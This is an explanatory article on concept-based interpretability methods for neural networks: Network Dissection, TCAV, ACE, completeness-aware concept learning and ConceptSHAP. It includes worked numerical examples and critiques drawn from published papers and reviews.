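# Open-world concept discovery: finding the concepts a neural network uses without a list fixed in advance

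## Concepts inside a network, and probing with a fixed list

Open-world concept discovery is a family of methods for finding the patterns a trained neural network uses, without specifying them in advance. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes computes long lists of numbers between the pixels and the answer. Nobody designs those numbers to mean anything, but some patterns among them recur whenever a picture contains stripes, a wheel, or grass. Discovery methods collect such patterns from the numbers and estimate how much each one matters to the output. The work started with image classifiers in 2019 and later extended to language models. Researchers use these methods to check whether a network relies on sensible evidence and to trace where its errors come from.

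The methods that came just before concept discovery, in 2017 and 2018, started with a list of concepts that people had named and illustrated with examples. Much of the vocabulary of concept discovery comes from these methods, and several discovery methods use one of their scores.

### Activations and concepts

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below, using weights set by training, and passes a new vector up. An input's activation at a layer is the vector the network computes for it there, and each entry belongs to one unit of the layer. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images in 2017, a unit is a small filter that the layer applies at every position, so each unit produces a coarse map of responses. These vectors are long. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 entries after the last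 convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 1,049,600 in a more recent model.

To study one layer, it helps to cut the network there. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write the network $f$ as two functions. The lower part $h$ takes an input $x$ to its activation $a = h(x)$, and the upper part $g$ takes the activation to the output, so that

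$$f(x) = g(h(x)).$$

(Schmalwasser's group swaps these two letters.) For a classifier, $g$ returns one logit (the score before conversion to a probability) per class, and $g_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Candidate concepts come from the vectors that $h$ produces, and $g$ determines how changing those vectors affects the output.

The definition of a concept is less settled. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, concede that a precise definition is not easy. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, define concepts as abstractions that generalise from particular instances, anything from a colour to a whole object. Most of the methods need only a narrower definition, in which a concept is a pattern in activations that recurs across inputs and that people can interpret.

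That pattern can be a direction, a cluster or a subspace. Suppose we cut a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn into small patches and compute the activation of each patch. If "grass" is a direction, the more grass a patch contains, the further its activation extends along a single vector. If "grass" is a cluster, the activations of grassy patches from many photographs lie close together, and the centre of the group represents the concept. If it is a subspace, grass takes up several directions, perhaps one running from green lawn to dry meadow and another from mown to long, and any mixture of them is still grass. With directions, a patch that is half grass and half fur can have a component along both. A method that sorts each activation into exactly one cluster must assign the patch to either grass or fur, which Fel and colleagues consider the main weakness of clustering.

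### Matching single units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues looked for concepts in individual units. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, whose labels include 584 kinds of object, 234 object parts, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. They then measured how well each unit worked as a detector for each label.

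For each unit $k$ they ran all the Broden images through the network and found the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the unit's coarse map to the size of the labelled image and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that carries the label $c$, the score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their union, summed over the images:

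$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Suppose a unit's regions cover 300 pixels, the regions labelled "lamp" cover 500, and 100 pixels belong to both. The union is 700 pixels, so the score is 100/700, or about 0.14. Bau's group called a unit a detector if its score passed 0.04, so this one would be a lamp detector. That threshold is lenient, but they report that moving it changes the number of detectors while the ranking of networks stays stable. If a unit passed for several labels, they kept the one with the highest score.

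For a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained on scenes, human raters accepted 71% of the resulting labels at the top convolutional layer and 37% at the lowest. Labels written by people were accepted 91% and 82% of the time. These figures cover only units for which people had already agreed on an interpretation. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result at the lowest layer to Broden, whose colours and textures did not describe most of those units well.

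They also tested whether single units are the right place to look for concepts. They took the space defined by the 256 units of AlexNet's top convolutional layer and rotated it at random, so that each new axis mixed all the old units. A rotation loses no information, since the rest of the network can undo it and give the same outputs. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary basis.

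Training therefore seems to place some concepts on individual units, but not necessarily all of them. The rotated layer still contains every direction that the original contained, and only a search that checks one axis at a time misses them. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports later work in which a linear combination of filters represented a concept better than any single filter, which is a reason to search among directions.

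### Testing a direction: concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by examples. For stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through $h$, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) $v_C$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing to the striped side. The analyst does not need many examples. For one class, Kim's group used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

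A direction that separates striped pictures from others does not yet say anything about zebras. For that, Kim's group takes the activation of a zebra photograph, moves it a tiny step along $v_C$, and measures how the zebra logit responds. In the notation above, the sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at input $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v_C) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

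The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of the images $X_k$ of that class for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

In an example with two units, three striped pictures have the activations (4, 4), (5, 3) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 4). Three random pictures have (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). Dividing the difference of the means, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6) without training a classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues compute CAVs in essentially this way, up to 63.6 times faster than with the usual classifier. They also prove that this method gives the same direction as a classical linear discriminant when both groups of activations form round Gaussian clouds.

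Suppose the gradients of the zebra logit at the activations of four zebra photographs are (2, 1), (1, −1), (0, 3) and (−1, 1). Their dot products with the CAV are 2.2, 0.2, 1.8 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as one of 2.2, because the score measures how often the concept raises the logit, not by how much. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead. The two choices differ most at the last layer before the logits, where $g_k$ is linear. The gradient there is the same for every image, so all the sensitivities share a sign and the score can only be 0 or 1.

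A more basic problem is that any set of pictures yields a CAV, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim's group therefore repeated the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its scores differed from 0.5. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the test. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes how the vector varies with the random examples and with the randomness of training the classifier that produces it, so a single CAV is best treated as one draw from a distribution.

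Even a stable CAV represents whatever its example pictures share, which may not be the concept the analyst intended. When Kim's group trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three highest-ranked pictures showed pinstripes.

Many of their results are reassuring and a little unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others exposed biases, such as the relevance of "female" to the class "apron". Better evidence for the method comes from an experiment with a known answer. Kim's group trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one depended on the text. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, however often the captions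 were wrong. For cucumbers, their relative reliance on picture and caption changed with the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its importance, identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. The test was small and used only two candidate concepts, both supplied by the experimenters, but it checked the TCAV scores against the networks' measured behaviour rather than intuition.

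Lee and colleagues report a standard objection to probes without the derivative step: a classifier trained separately from the network may pick up a correlation in the activations that the network never uses. TCAV partly answers this objection because it takes the derivative through $g$.

### What a fixed list misses

Network Dissection cannot report a concept that Broden lacks. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching such a concept gets a low score, however clear it is to a person. Such a unit may instead get the label of a similar concept. For example, people described one unit as "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labeled it "crosswalk".

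TCAV has no fixed inventory, but someone has to think of each concept and find pictures of it. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the space of possible concepts may have no limit and that people may choose the wrong ones to test. Their method, ACE, clusters image segments without labels. In a standard ImageNet classifier, ACE found that the most important concept for recognising basketball was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst using TCAV would very likely have tested the ball, might well have got a high score, and would have had no particular reason to test clothing as well.

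A longer list helps somewhat. CLIP-Dissect, which Lee's survey describes, replaces the labelled pictures with the 20,000 most common English words and uses a model that places images and words in a shared space. It still cannot return an answer outside the list.

Kowal and colleagues call interpretability closed-world when "a labelled dataset defines the concepts of interest", and they place Network Dissection and TCAV in this category. They call it open-world when it supports the discovery of new and previously unlabelled concepts, as ACE does. *Position* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild activations from a large dictionary, using few entries at a time), describes known concepts as inputs to a method and unknown concepts as outputs.

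The same paper accepts that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler baselines when the concept is known beforehand, and defends them as tools for finding unknown concepts. It seems right to use simpler methods for known concepts and sparse autoencoders for unknown ones. For example, Kim's group applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease for which doctors already had a list of diagnostic signs. The test showed that the network gave weight to one of these signs, which indicates moderate disease, when it graded mild cases. This fitted its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

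### Two steps, and why one is not enough

Discovery has two steps. Extraction turns a set of activations into candidate concepts, and importance scoring then measures how much each candidate affects the output. Fel and colleagues found this structure in all the concept-based methods they reviewed, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) keeps it.

Extraction alone does not show which concepts a network uses, because a pattern can account for much of the activations without affecting the network's output. Fel's group gives the example of the St Bernard photograph, where "grass" may be important for characterising the activations yet play no part in classifying the dog.

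Suppose the layer has two units, the grass vector is (1, 0), and the dog's-head vector is (0, 1). The photograph's activation is (3, 2), or three parts grass and two parts head, and the St Bernard logit is the second entry. Leaving out the grass gives a squared reconstruction error (the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one) of 9, but the logit stays at 2. Leaving out the head gives an error of 4, but the logit drops to 0. Grass therefore ranks first by how much of the activation it explains and last by its effect on the logit.

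This also happens in real networks. Ghorbani's group notes that asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its segments should form a good cluster, but the lettering "Police" turned out to be important for the class and asphalt did not. Importance scoring cannot work alone either, because it needs candidate concepts to score. In TCAV the user supplies these candidates, while in discovery they have to come from extraction.

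### Why discovery is harder than probing

Testing a probe on labelled examples it has not seen can reveal that it fails. Kim's group tested each classifier this way and found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects became separable only at higher layers. Concept discovery has no labels to test against. One can measure how well a set of concepts rebuilds the activations, but the St Bernard example shows that this is little evidence of whether the network uses them. It also does not settle which concepts are right. For example, the activation (3, 2) is three times (1, 0) plus twice (0, 1), but it is also twice (1, 1) plus once (1, 0). Both pairs of vectors rebuild it perfectly, although (1, 1) blends grass and head. A method needs a further assumption to prefer one pair, and whether such assumptions leave only one answer is a separate question.

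Researchers also have to choose the number of concepts and the layer before the method runs. Many methods need a number at the start, even though Kowal and colleagues list how many concepts there are among the open questions about networks. Ghorbani's group tried several layers and settled on one as a compromise, because earlier layers were better at grouping textures and colours and later ones at grouping objects.

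The choice of images matters just as much. Fel and colleagues point out that principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, may miss a dog's head if every photograph in the set contains one. Adding photographs of other classes makes the presence of the head vary, even though the network has not changed. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) reports that the result also depends heavily on the representation, the procedure for identifying concepts, and the metric for importance.

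Finally, a discovered concept doesn't come with a name, as a probe's concept does. The discovery method returns a vector and some pictures that match it, and usually a person has to look at the pictures and choose a name. People can agree that a pattern is real and still disagree about what it is. In AlexNet, human annotators called one unit a window detector, while its best match in Broden was a chequered texture.

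## Clustering image segments, and asking whether the clusters suffice (2019 to 2020)

ACE (automated concept-based explanation) removes the need to collect the example pictures that TCAV requires. Ghorbani and colleagues cut photographs of a class into segments and group the segments whose activations lie close together. Each group then replaces the example pictures, and TCAV scores it as usual.

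Ghorbani and colleagues wanted the groups to have three properties. "Meaningfulness" requires that an example of a concept make sense on its own, as a patch of zebra skin does but a single pixel does not, and that different people read similar meanings into it. "Coherency" requires that examples of one concept look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. A concept has "importance" if it is necessary for the network to predict the class correctly. They offered these properties as a starting point, not a complete definition, but a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where they presented ACE, still found them ill-defined. The reviewer wrote that cars are a meaningful concept, yet two cars can look very different, and that a zebra pattern might count as a high-level concept or just a texture. This complaint about the wording seems fair, but the experiments that go with the three properties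 are defined more precisely.

### From photographs to clusters

ACE explains one class at a time. Ghorbani's group randomly picked 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, took 50 training photographs of each, and applied ACE to Inception-V3, a standard ImageNet classifier.

They used a fast algorithm called SLIC to cut every photograph into superpixels, connected regions of similar colour. They segmented each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the large segments could capture objects and the small ones parts and textures. This gave 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 per class.

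Inception-V3 accepts only images of a fixed size, but segments vary in shape. ACE therefore stretches each segment to the input size, ignoring its proportions, and fills the remaining pixels with the grey that the network treats as zero. It then records the activation at a late layer, "mixed_8". It measures how alike two segments look by the distance between their activations, because earlier research had found that distances in the late layers of image classifiers match human judgements of similarity well.

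The grouping algorithm, k-means, starts with $K$ provisional centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves every centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. For example, four activations with a single entry each, 1, 2, 8 and 9, might start with centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, 2, 8 and 9 are assigned to the second centre, which moves to their mean, about 6.3. The activation 2 is now closer to the first centre, so the second round assigns it there. The centres then move to 1.5 and 8.5, and the assignments no longer change.

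Ghorbani's group set $K$ to 25, kept only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and discarded clusters that were unlikely to represent the class. They kept a cluster if it had segments from more than half of the photographs, more than 50 segments from more than a quarter of the photographs, or more than 100 segments in total. (These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no cluster has more than 40 segments afterwards.) For example, the many similar segments of lawn in a single photograph form a tight cluster that has little to do with the class, and this rule removes it. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain, so ACE discards at least 86%.

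The number 25 has no deeper justification. Ghorbani's group tried two algorithms that do not need the number of clusters set in advance. One of them, affinity propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which then had to be merged further. K-means gave the best results.

For each surviving cluster, ACE trains a CAV on the segments and computes the TCAV score for the class. Any other importance score could be used instead. In 2025, Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the procedure with their faster CAVs, at a different layer of Inception-V3. Stripes were an important concept for the lionfish with either kind of CAV, and the top scores were similar, 0.78 with the new CAVs and 0.73 with the old.

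### What people made of the clusters

To test coherency, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked them to find the one that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's clusters and 15 used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Participants chose correctly 99% of the time for the clusters and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts, where guessing would succeed one time in six. The clusters probably scored slightly higher partly because trimming leaves only the segments closest to each centre.

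A further test checked whether people found the concepts meaningful. Thirty people saw four segments of one concept beside four random segments from photographs of the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, but agreed much less when they described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most frequent word or a synonym of it (a caption in the paper gives 55%), and 77% of the descriptions were among the two most frequent. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

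People agreed almost unanimously that the segments belonged together, but far less about what the segments had in common. This disagreement matters because the cluster could represent either faces or people, and a network that responds to faces should behave differently on a photograph of someone from behind than one that responds to people.

### Adding, removing and stitching concepts

Those tests concern how the clusters look to people. To test whether Inception-V3 depends on the clusters, Ghorbani's group adapted two existing measures from pixels to concepts. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set from which the network can predict the class. The smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. The group added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores instead of searching for the smallest sets.

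They used 1,000 validation photographs from the same 100 classes, segmented each one as before, and assigned every segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. Adding only the top five brought accuracy "within 80% of the original accuracy", which presumably means at least four fifths of it. They also plotted results for concepts taken in random and reversed order, to check whether removing any five would have a similar effect.

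Those checks do not account for the size of the concepts. If high-scoring concepts also cover more of the image, removing them destroys more pixels, and accuracy would drop faster even if the scores were uninformative. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They used ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50, and filled the removed areas with an algorithm that extends the surrounding image. Accuracy fell more slowly when they removed ACE's concepts than when they removed those of their own method, MCD, which represents each concept by a subspace. This result favors MCD, but its inventors ran the comparison, and ACE was at some disadvantage because it ranks concepts only for a whole class, while MCD ranked them for each image.

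They also point out that the method with the steepest curve doesn't necessarily find the best concepts. If a method put the whole object into one concept, removing that concept would destroy the prediction in a single step and explain nothing. Two of the methods they tested, both restricted to perpendicular directions, came close to this, because accuracy hardly fell further after they removed the first concept.

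Ghorbani and colleagues also made 100 new images for each class by placing examples of its four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% correctly for over half of the classes. The paper gives the chance level as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%. The results fit other research from the time, which found that image classifiers rely heavily on texture and can do surprisingly well using local details while ignoring how they are arranged.

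The stitched images also strengthen the finding about basketball. TCAV had tested only tiny steps in the jersey direction. In the stitched images, jerseys seemed to be enough for the network to classify an image as "basketball", even when the image showed no game. Some other results are harder to judge by intuition. For example, lights were more important than seats for the class "carousel".

### Problems with the segments

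Most of the criticism of ACE concerns what happens to a segment before clustering. Inception-V3 was trained on whole photographs, but ACE gives it a stretched segment on a grey background. Vielhaben and colleagues object that such images differ from the network's training data, have distorted proportions and lack information about scale. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, add that filler colours are often not neutral and can bias the prediction. The filler may influence which segments end up close together, and it may also affect the CAV, which ACE trains on the same padded segments.

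Ghorbani and colleagues saw the loss of scale partly as a benefit. ACE put two car windows into one concept although one was twice the size of the other. That grouping is right if the network treats large and small windows alike, but ACE cannot test whether it does, because resizing removes the size difference before the network computes any activations.

Another objection is that SLIC uses only the image's pixels. It produces the same segments for any network and layer, so they need not correspond to anything the layer encodes. For example, if a network responds to the contrast between black and white stripes, a segmentation into 80 pieces may separate the black stripes from the white ones. The coarser segmentations would probably keep the stripes together, which is a good reason for using three resolutions, but ACE does not check which resolution suits the layer.

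Finally, k-means assigns each segment to exactly one concept, even when the segment contains several textures or objects. Ghorbani's group acknowledge that fast segmentation sometimes produces such segments. Using three resolutions reduces the problem a little, because every pixel belongs to three segments and can contribute to three clusters, such as "wheel" at one resolution and "side of a car" at another.

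Some clusters were poor for less clear reasons. A few were incoherent, although none of these reached the top five for any of the 100 classes. Others looked like duplicates. For example, ACE produced wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani's group could not say whether the network represents them differently or they should be merged.

The NeurIPS reviewer who disliked the three properties also objected to the claim that ACE removes the need for people. The reviewer argued that if the segmentation produces garbage, nobody can use the resulting concepts to debug a network. Later users partly agreed. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) calls ACE and TCAV the most widespread approaches to concept-based explanation, but it also describes a tool in which people correct the patches that make no sense.

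Better segmentation has since removed some of these problems. Grobrügge's group replaced the superpixels with masks from Segment Anything, a large segmentation model, and passed the mask through the network's layers along with the image, which makes most of the filler unnecessary. *ConceptScope* (2025) argues that this version finds objects and backgrounds, such as "airplane" or "sky", but does poorly on textures, colours and subtypes, which sparse autoencoders pick up. Better masks seem to make the segments easier for people to recognise without bringing them closer to what the layer encodes.

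### How much of the accuracy the concepts recover

None of ACE's scores shows whether the surviving concepts are together enough to explain the network's predictions. Grobrügge and colleagues note that ACE discards segments and clusters without measuring how much information is lost. Yeh, Kim and colleagues had already pointed out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019, accepted by NeurIPS in 2020) that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from sufficient to explain the predictions. They proposed measuring sufficiency as the share of the network's accuracy recoverable from the concepts alone.

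The method from Yeh's group needs no segmentation, because a convolutional layer already has an activation for each position in the image. In VGG-16, an older classifier, the last convolutional block gives a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, and each position corresponds to a 164 by 164 pixel square of the 224 by 224 input. An image's activation therefore splits into $T = 49$ vectors, $a_1, \dots, a_T$, which the group scales to length 1. A concept is a direction $c_j$, also of length 1.

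The dot product $a_t \cdot c_j$ measures how close part $t$ is to concept $j$. Yeh's group sets it to zero if it falls below a threshold $\beta$, because a low value only means that the concept is absent. They then rescale the $m$ results for each part to length 1 and join the results for all parts into one long vector, $v_c(x)$, the concept scores of the image. For example, the part (0.8, 0.6) has the dot products 0.8, 0.6 and 0 with the concepts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8), and $v_c(x)$ contains only these three numbers for that part.

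A small network $\psi$ then tries to rebuild the full activation from the concept scores, and the original upper layers $g$ turn the rebuilt activation into a prediction. The completeness score compares the accuracy of this detour with that of the original network $f$:

$$\eta(c_1,\dots,c_m) = \frac{\sup_{\psi} P\left[y = \arg\max_k g_k(\psi(v_c(x)))\right] - a_r}{P\left[y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)\right] - a_r}.$$

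Here $y$ is the true label, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and the supremum means using the best available $\psi$. The score is 0 if the concepts allow nothing better than guessing and 1 if they recover the network's full accuracy. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the network is right 90% of the time but only 70% of the time when its predictions go through the concepts. The score is then (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75.

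One could also train a new classifier to predict labels directly from concept scores. Yeh's group keep $g$ so that the score depends on the network they want to explain, and because training $\psi$ alone takes much less computation. In their experiments, $\psi$ had two layers and 500 hidden units.

The completeness score can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose the input consists of $m$ independent coin flips, each flip is a concept, and the network outputs whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can only guess the output, so $m-1$ concepts have a completeness of 0 and all $m$ have a completeness of 1. A TCAV score may miss such concepts because it assumes that a small step along the concept changes the output in a consistent direction. A NeurIPS reviewer of *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*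 (2020) thought the example was pathological, because a subset of concepts usually carries partial information.

A completeness score of 1 establishes less than the name suggests, for two reasons. First, the formula compares accuracies, not individual predictions. If the network and the detour each get 90 of 100 pictures right, the completeness is 1, even though they could disagree on as many as 20 of the pictures. Second, the score does not depend on how the information is divided among the concepts. Leaving the threshold aside, two sets of directions that span the same space contain the same information, and a sufficiently flexible $\psi$ can convert one into the other. In the St Bernard example, grass and head are therefore exactly as complete as grass and a blend of the two. High completeness means that the concepts keep nearly all the information the classification needs, but not that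 the network works with these concepts rather than mixtures of them.

Yeh's group recognised part of this, remarking that a set of concepts with high completeness may make no sense to people. They suggested that the network may then rely on concepts that are hard to explain. The result also depends on choices that the definition leaves open. Another reviewer listed the design of $\psi$, the number of concepts, the threshold and the layer, and objected to the advice to move down from the output until reaching a layer "that the user is happy with". The reviewer later wrote that the group's reply had dealt with these questions convincingly.

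Vielhaben and colleagues later avoided $\psi$ by computing a completeness score from the weights of the network's last layer. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) continued the research on such guarantees.

### Learning concepts for completeness

A measure of completeness can also serve as a target. Yeh and colleagues learned the concept vectors and $\psi$ together, by gradient descent, with the original network frozen. In the notation used here, they maximised

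$$\log p_y(\psi(v_c(x))) + R(c),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the upper layers give to the true label after the detour. This term rewards concepts that preserve the information needed for the prediction. On its own it would accept any mixture of directions, so the second term favours concepts that people can recognise:

$$R(c) = \lambda_1 \frac{1}{mK} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{a \in T_k} a \cdot c_k \; - \; \lambda_2 \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k.$$

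$T_k$ contains the $K$ activations of image parts that lie closest to concept $k$. (This $K$ is a number of neighbours, not the $K$ of k-means.) The first half of $R$ pulls each concept towards a group of real image parts, so that its nearest examples resemble one another, and the second half pushes the concepts apart. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how much each half counts. Yeh's group recommend making them as large as possible while the completeness stays high, usually above 0.95.

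ACE clusters the segments first and uses the output only afterwards, to score the clusters. Yeh's method uses the output to guide the search itself, so the grass behind the St Bernard would add nothing to the first term. Principal component analysis minimises only the reconstruction error and doesn't use the output. Yeh's group prove that it maximises a version of completeness only under very strict conditions, including upper layers that preserve all distances. In real networks, a small reconstruction error can cause a large change in the output.

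The method was tested on artificial images whose concepts were known in advance. Each of 15 shapes appeared in an image with a probability of one half, in a random colour and place. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels, but these depended only on the first five shapes, in combinations such as "either shape 2 or shape 3, but not both". Every method had to return five concepts. Twenty graduate students then looked at the ten nearest image parts for each concept and named the shape those parts had in common. Each student judged two methods, and each method had eight judges.

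| Method | Correct shapes (of 5) | Answers that matched the majority (of 5) | Automatic alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE with superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 | not reported |

The alignment score measures how accurately the best-matching concept vectors detect the five shapes. The other methods failed by returning the same shape twice, mixing two shapes in one concept, or returning a shape unrelated to the labels. The judges mostly agreed with one another even when the shape was wrong, which shows that people can find a concept clear when it has nothing to do with the output.

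K-means found almost four of the five relevant shapes, even though it ignores the network's output. Five shapes drawn at random from the 15 would include fewer than two of them on average. Presumably training had already made the relevant shapes more prominent in the activations. So the activations alone contain a good deal of evidence about what a network uses, at least in a small network with clean, separate shapes. This setting also suits the new method best, because a complete set of five concepts is known to exist.

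The results on real photographs were less clear-cut. Yeh's group applied the method to an Inception-V3 network that classified 50 kinds of animal with an accuracy of 0.9. They learned 70 concepts from 26,905 images, then removed one of any two whose dot product exceeded 0.95, which left 53. Nearly a quarter of the concepts were therefore near-copies of others, despite the term that pushes concepts apart. The set had the highest completeness of all the methods compared, and a version trained without the completeness term did much worse. Both results are roughly what one would expect, since only the full method optimises completeness.

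ACE looks for concepts within one class, but this method finds one set for all 50 classes, and several of its concepts were shared between classes. One, whose nearest examples show grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another showed an oval head with large round eyes, common to rabbits, squirrels and weasels. The researchers wrote these descriptions themselves, and their study with human judges covered only the artificial shapes. Years later, Grobrügge's group still listed this gap among the method's weaknesses. A NeurIPS reviewer suspected that k-means or principal component analysis would have produced a similar set of animal pictures.

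### Dividing completeness with Shapley values

Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts, so scoring each concept takes a second calculation. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept B alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.8. They overlap, so the calculation must divide the credit for the overlap between them. Adding A first gives A 0.6 and B the remaining 0.2. Adding B first gives B 0.5 and A the remaining 0.3. Averaging over both orders gives A (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45 and B (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35, which sum to the pair's completeness of 0.8.

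These averages are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Yeh and colleagues call their version ConceptSHAP. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the score of concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!} \left[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\right].$$

The bracket is the gain from adding the concept to a subset $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before it. With two concepts, both fractions are one half, as in the example. ConceptSHAP gives credit to concepts that work only in combination. In the coin-flip case, each flip has a completeness of 0 alone and the two together have a completeness of 1, so each receives 0.5.

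The argument for this formula is that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The scores must sum to the completeness of the whole set. Two concepts that contribute equally to every subset must receive the same score, and a concept that never contributes anything must receive 0. If two completeness measures are combined in a weighted sum, the scores must combine with the same weights. Yeh's group also define a completeness score for each class from that class's images. Because of the last condition, a concept's overall score is the average of its scores for the separate classes, weighted by class size.

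These conditions are reasonable for dividing money, but when they are used to rank concepts, duplicates can change the ranking. Suppose the method also returns A′, an exact copy of A. The total is still 0.8, but A and A′ now split the credit for what they both contribute. B contributes 0.5 when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 0.2 otherwise, so it receives 0.3. A and A′ receive 0.25 each. B now ranks above A, although the network has not changed. Deleting near-copies from the animal concepts, which Yeh's group describe as an ad hoc step, is therefore more important than it looks. ACE's three kinds of ocean would raise the same difficulty.

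The scores also take too much computation to calculate exactly, because the sum runs over all subsets of the other concepts, and 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets. Yeh's group therefore estimated them by regression. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021), a follow-up, reduced the computation from exponential to polynomial in its own version, which also explains individual predictions.

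In an experiment with film reviews, Yeh's group trained a small convolutional network to separate positive from negative reviews, with an accuracy of 0.9, and treated every ten consecutive words as one part. Four concepts were enough for a completeness of 0.97. The network has only one distinction to make and the concepts all concern sentiment, so this result is not very surprising. Concept 1 contained phrases with words such as "worst", "awful" and "waste". Concept 2 was more mildly negative, and its phrases often included "not", "too" and "even". Concepts 3 and 4 were mostly positive, and "excellent" and "wonderful" were frequent in concept 4. The ConceptSHAP scores were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. They sum to 0.90, though the first of the four conditions requires 0.97, perhaps because they are estimates.

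For each concept, the group then added five typical phrases to the end of every test review. The average prediction, on a scale from negative to positive, was 0.516 before the change. It moved in the expected direction for all four concepts, to 0.103 for concept 1, 0.364 for concept 2, 0.594 for concept 3 and 0.678 for concept 4. A reviewer asked for a control with random words, since any odd ending might shift the prediction, and later marked the point as addressed.

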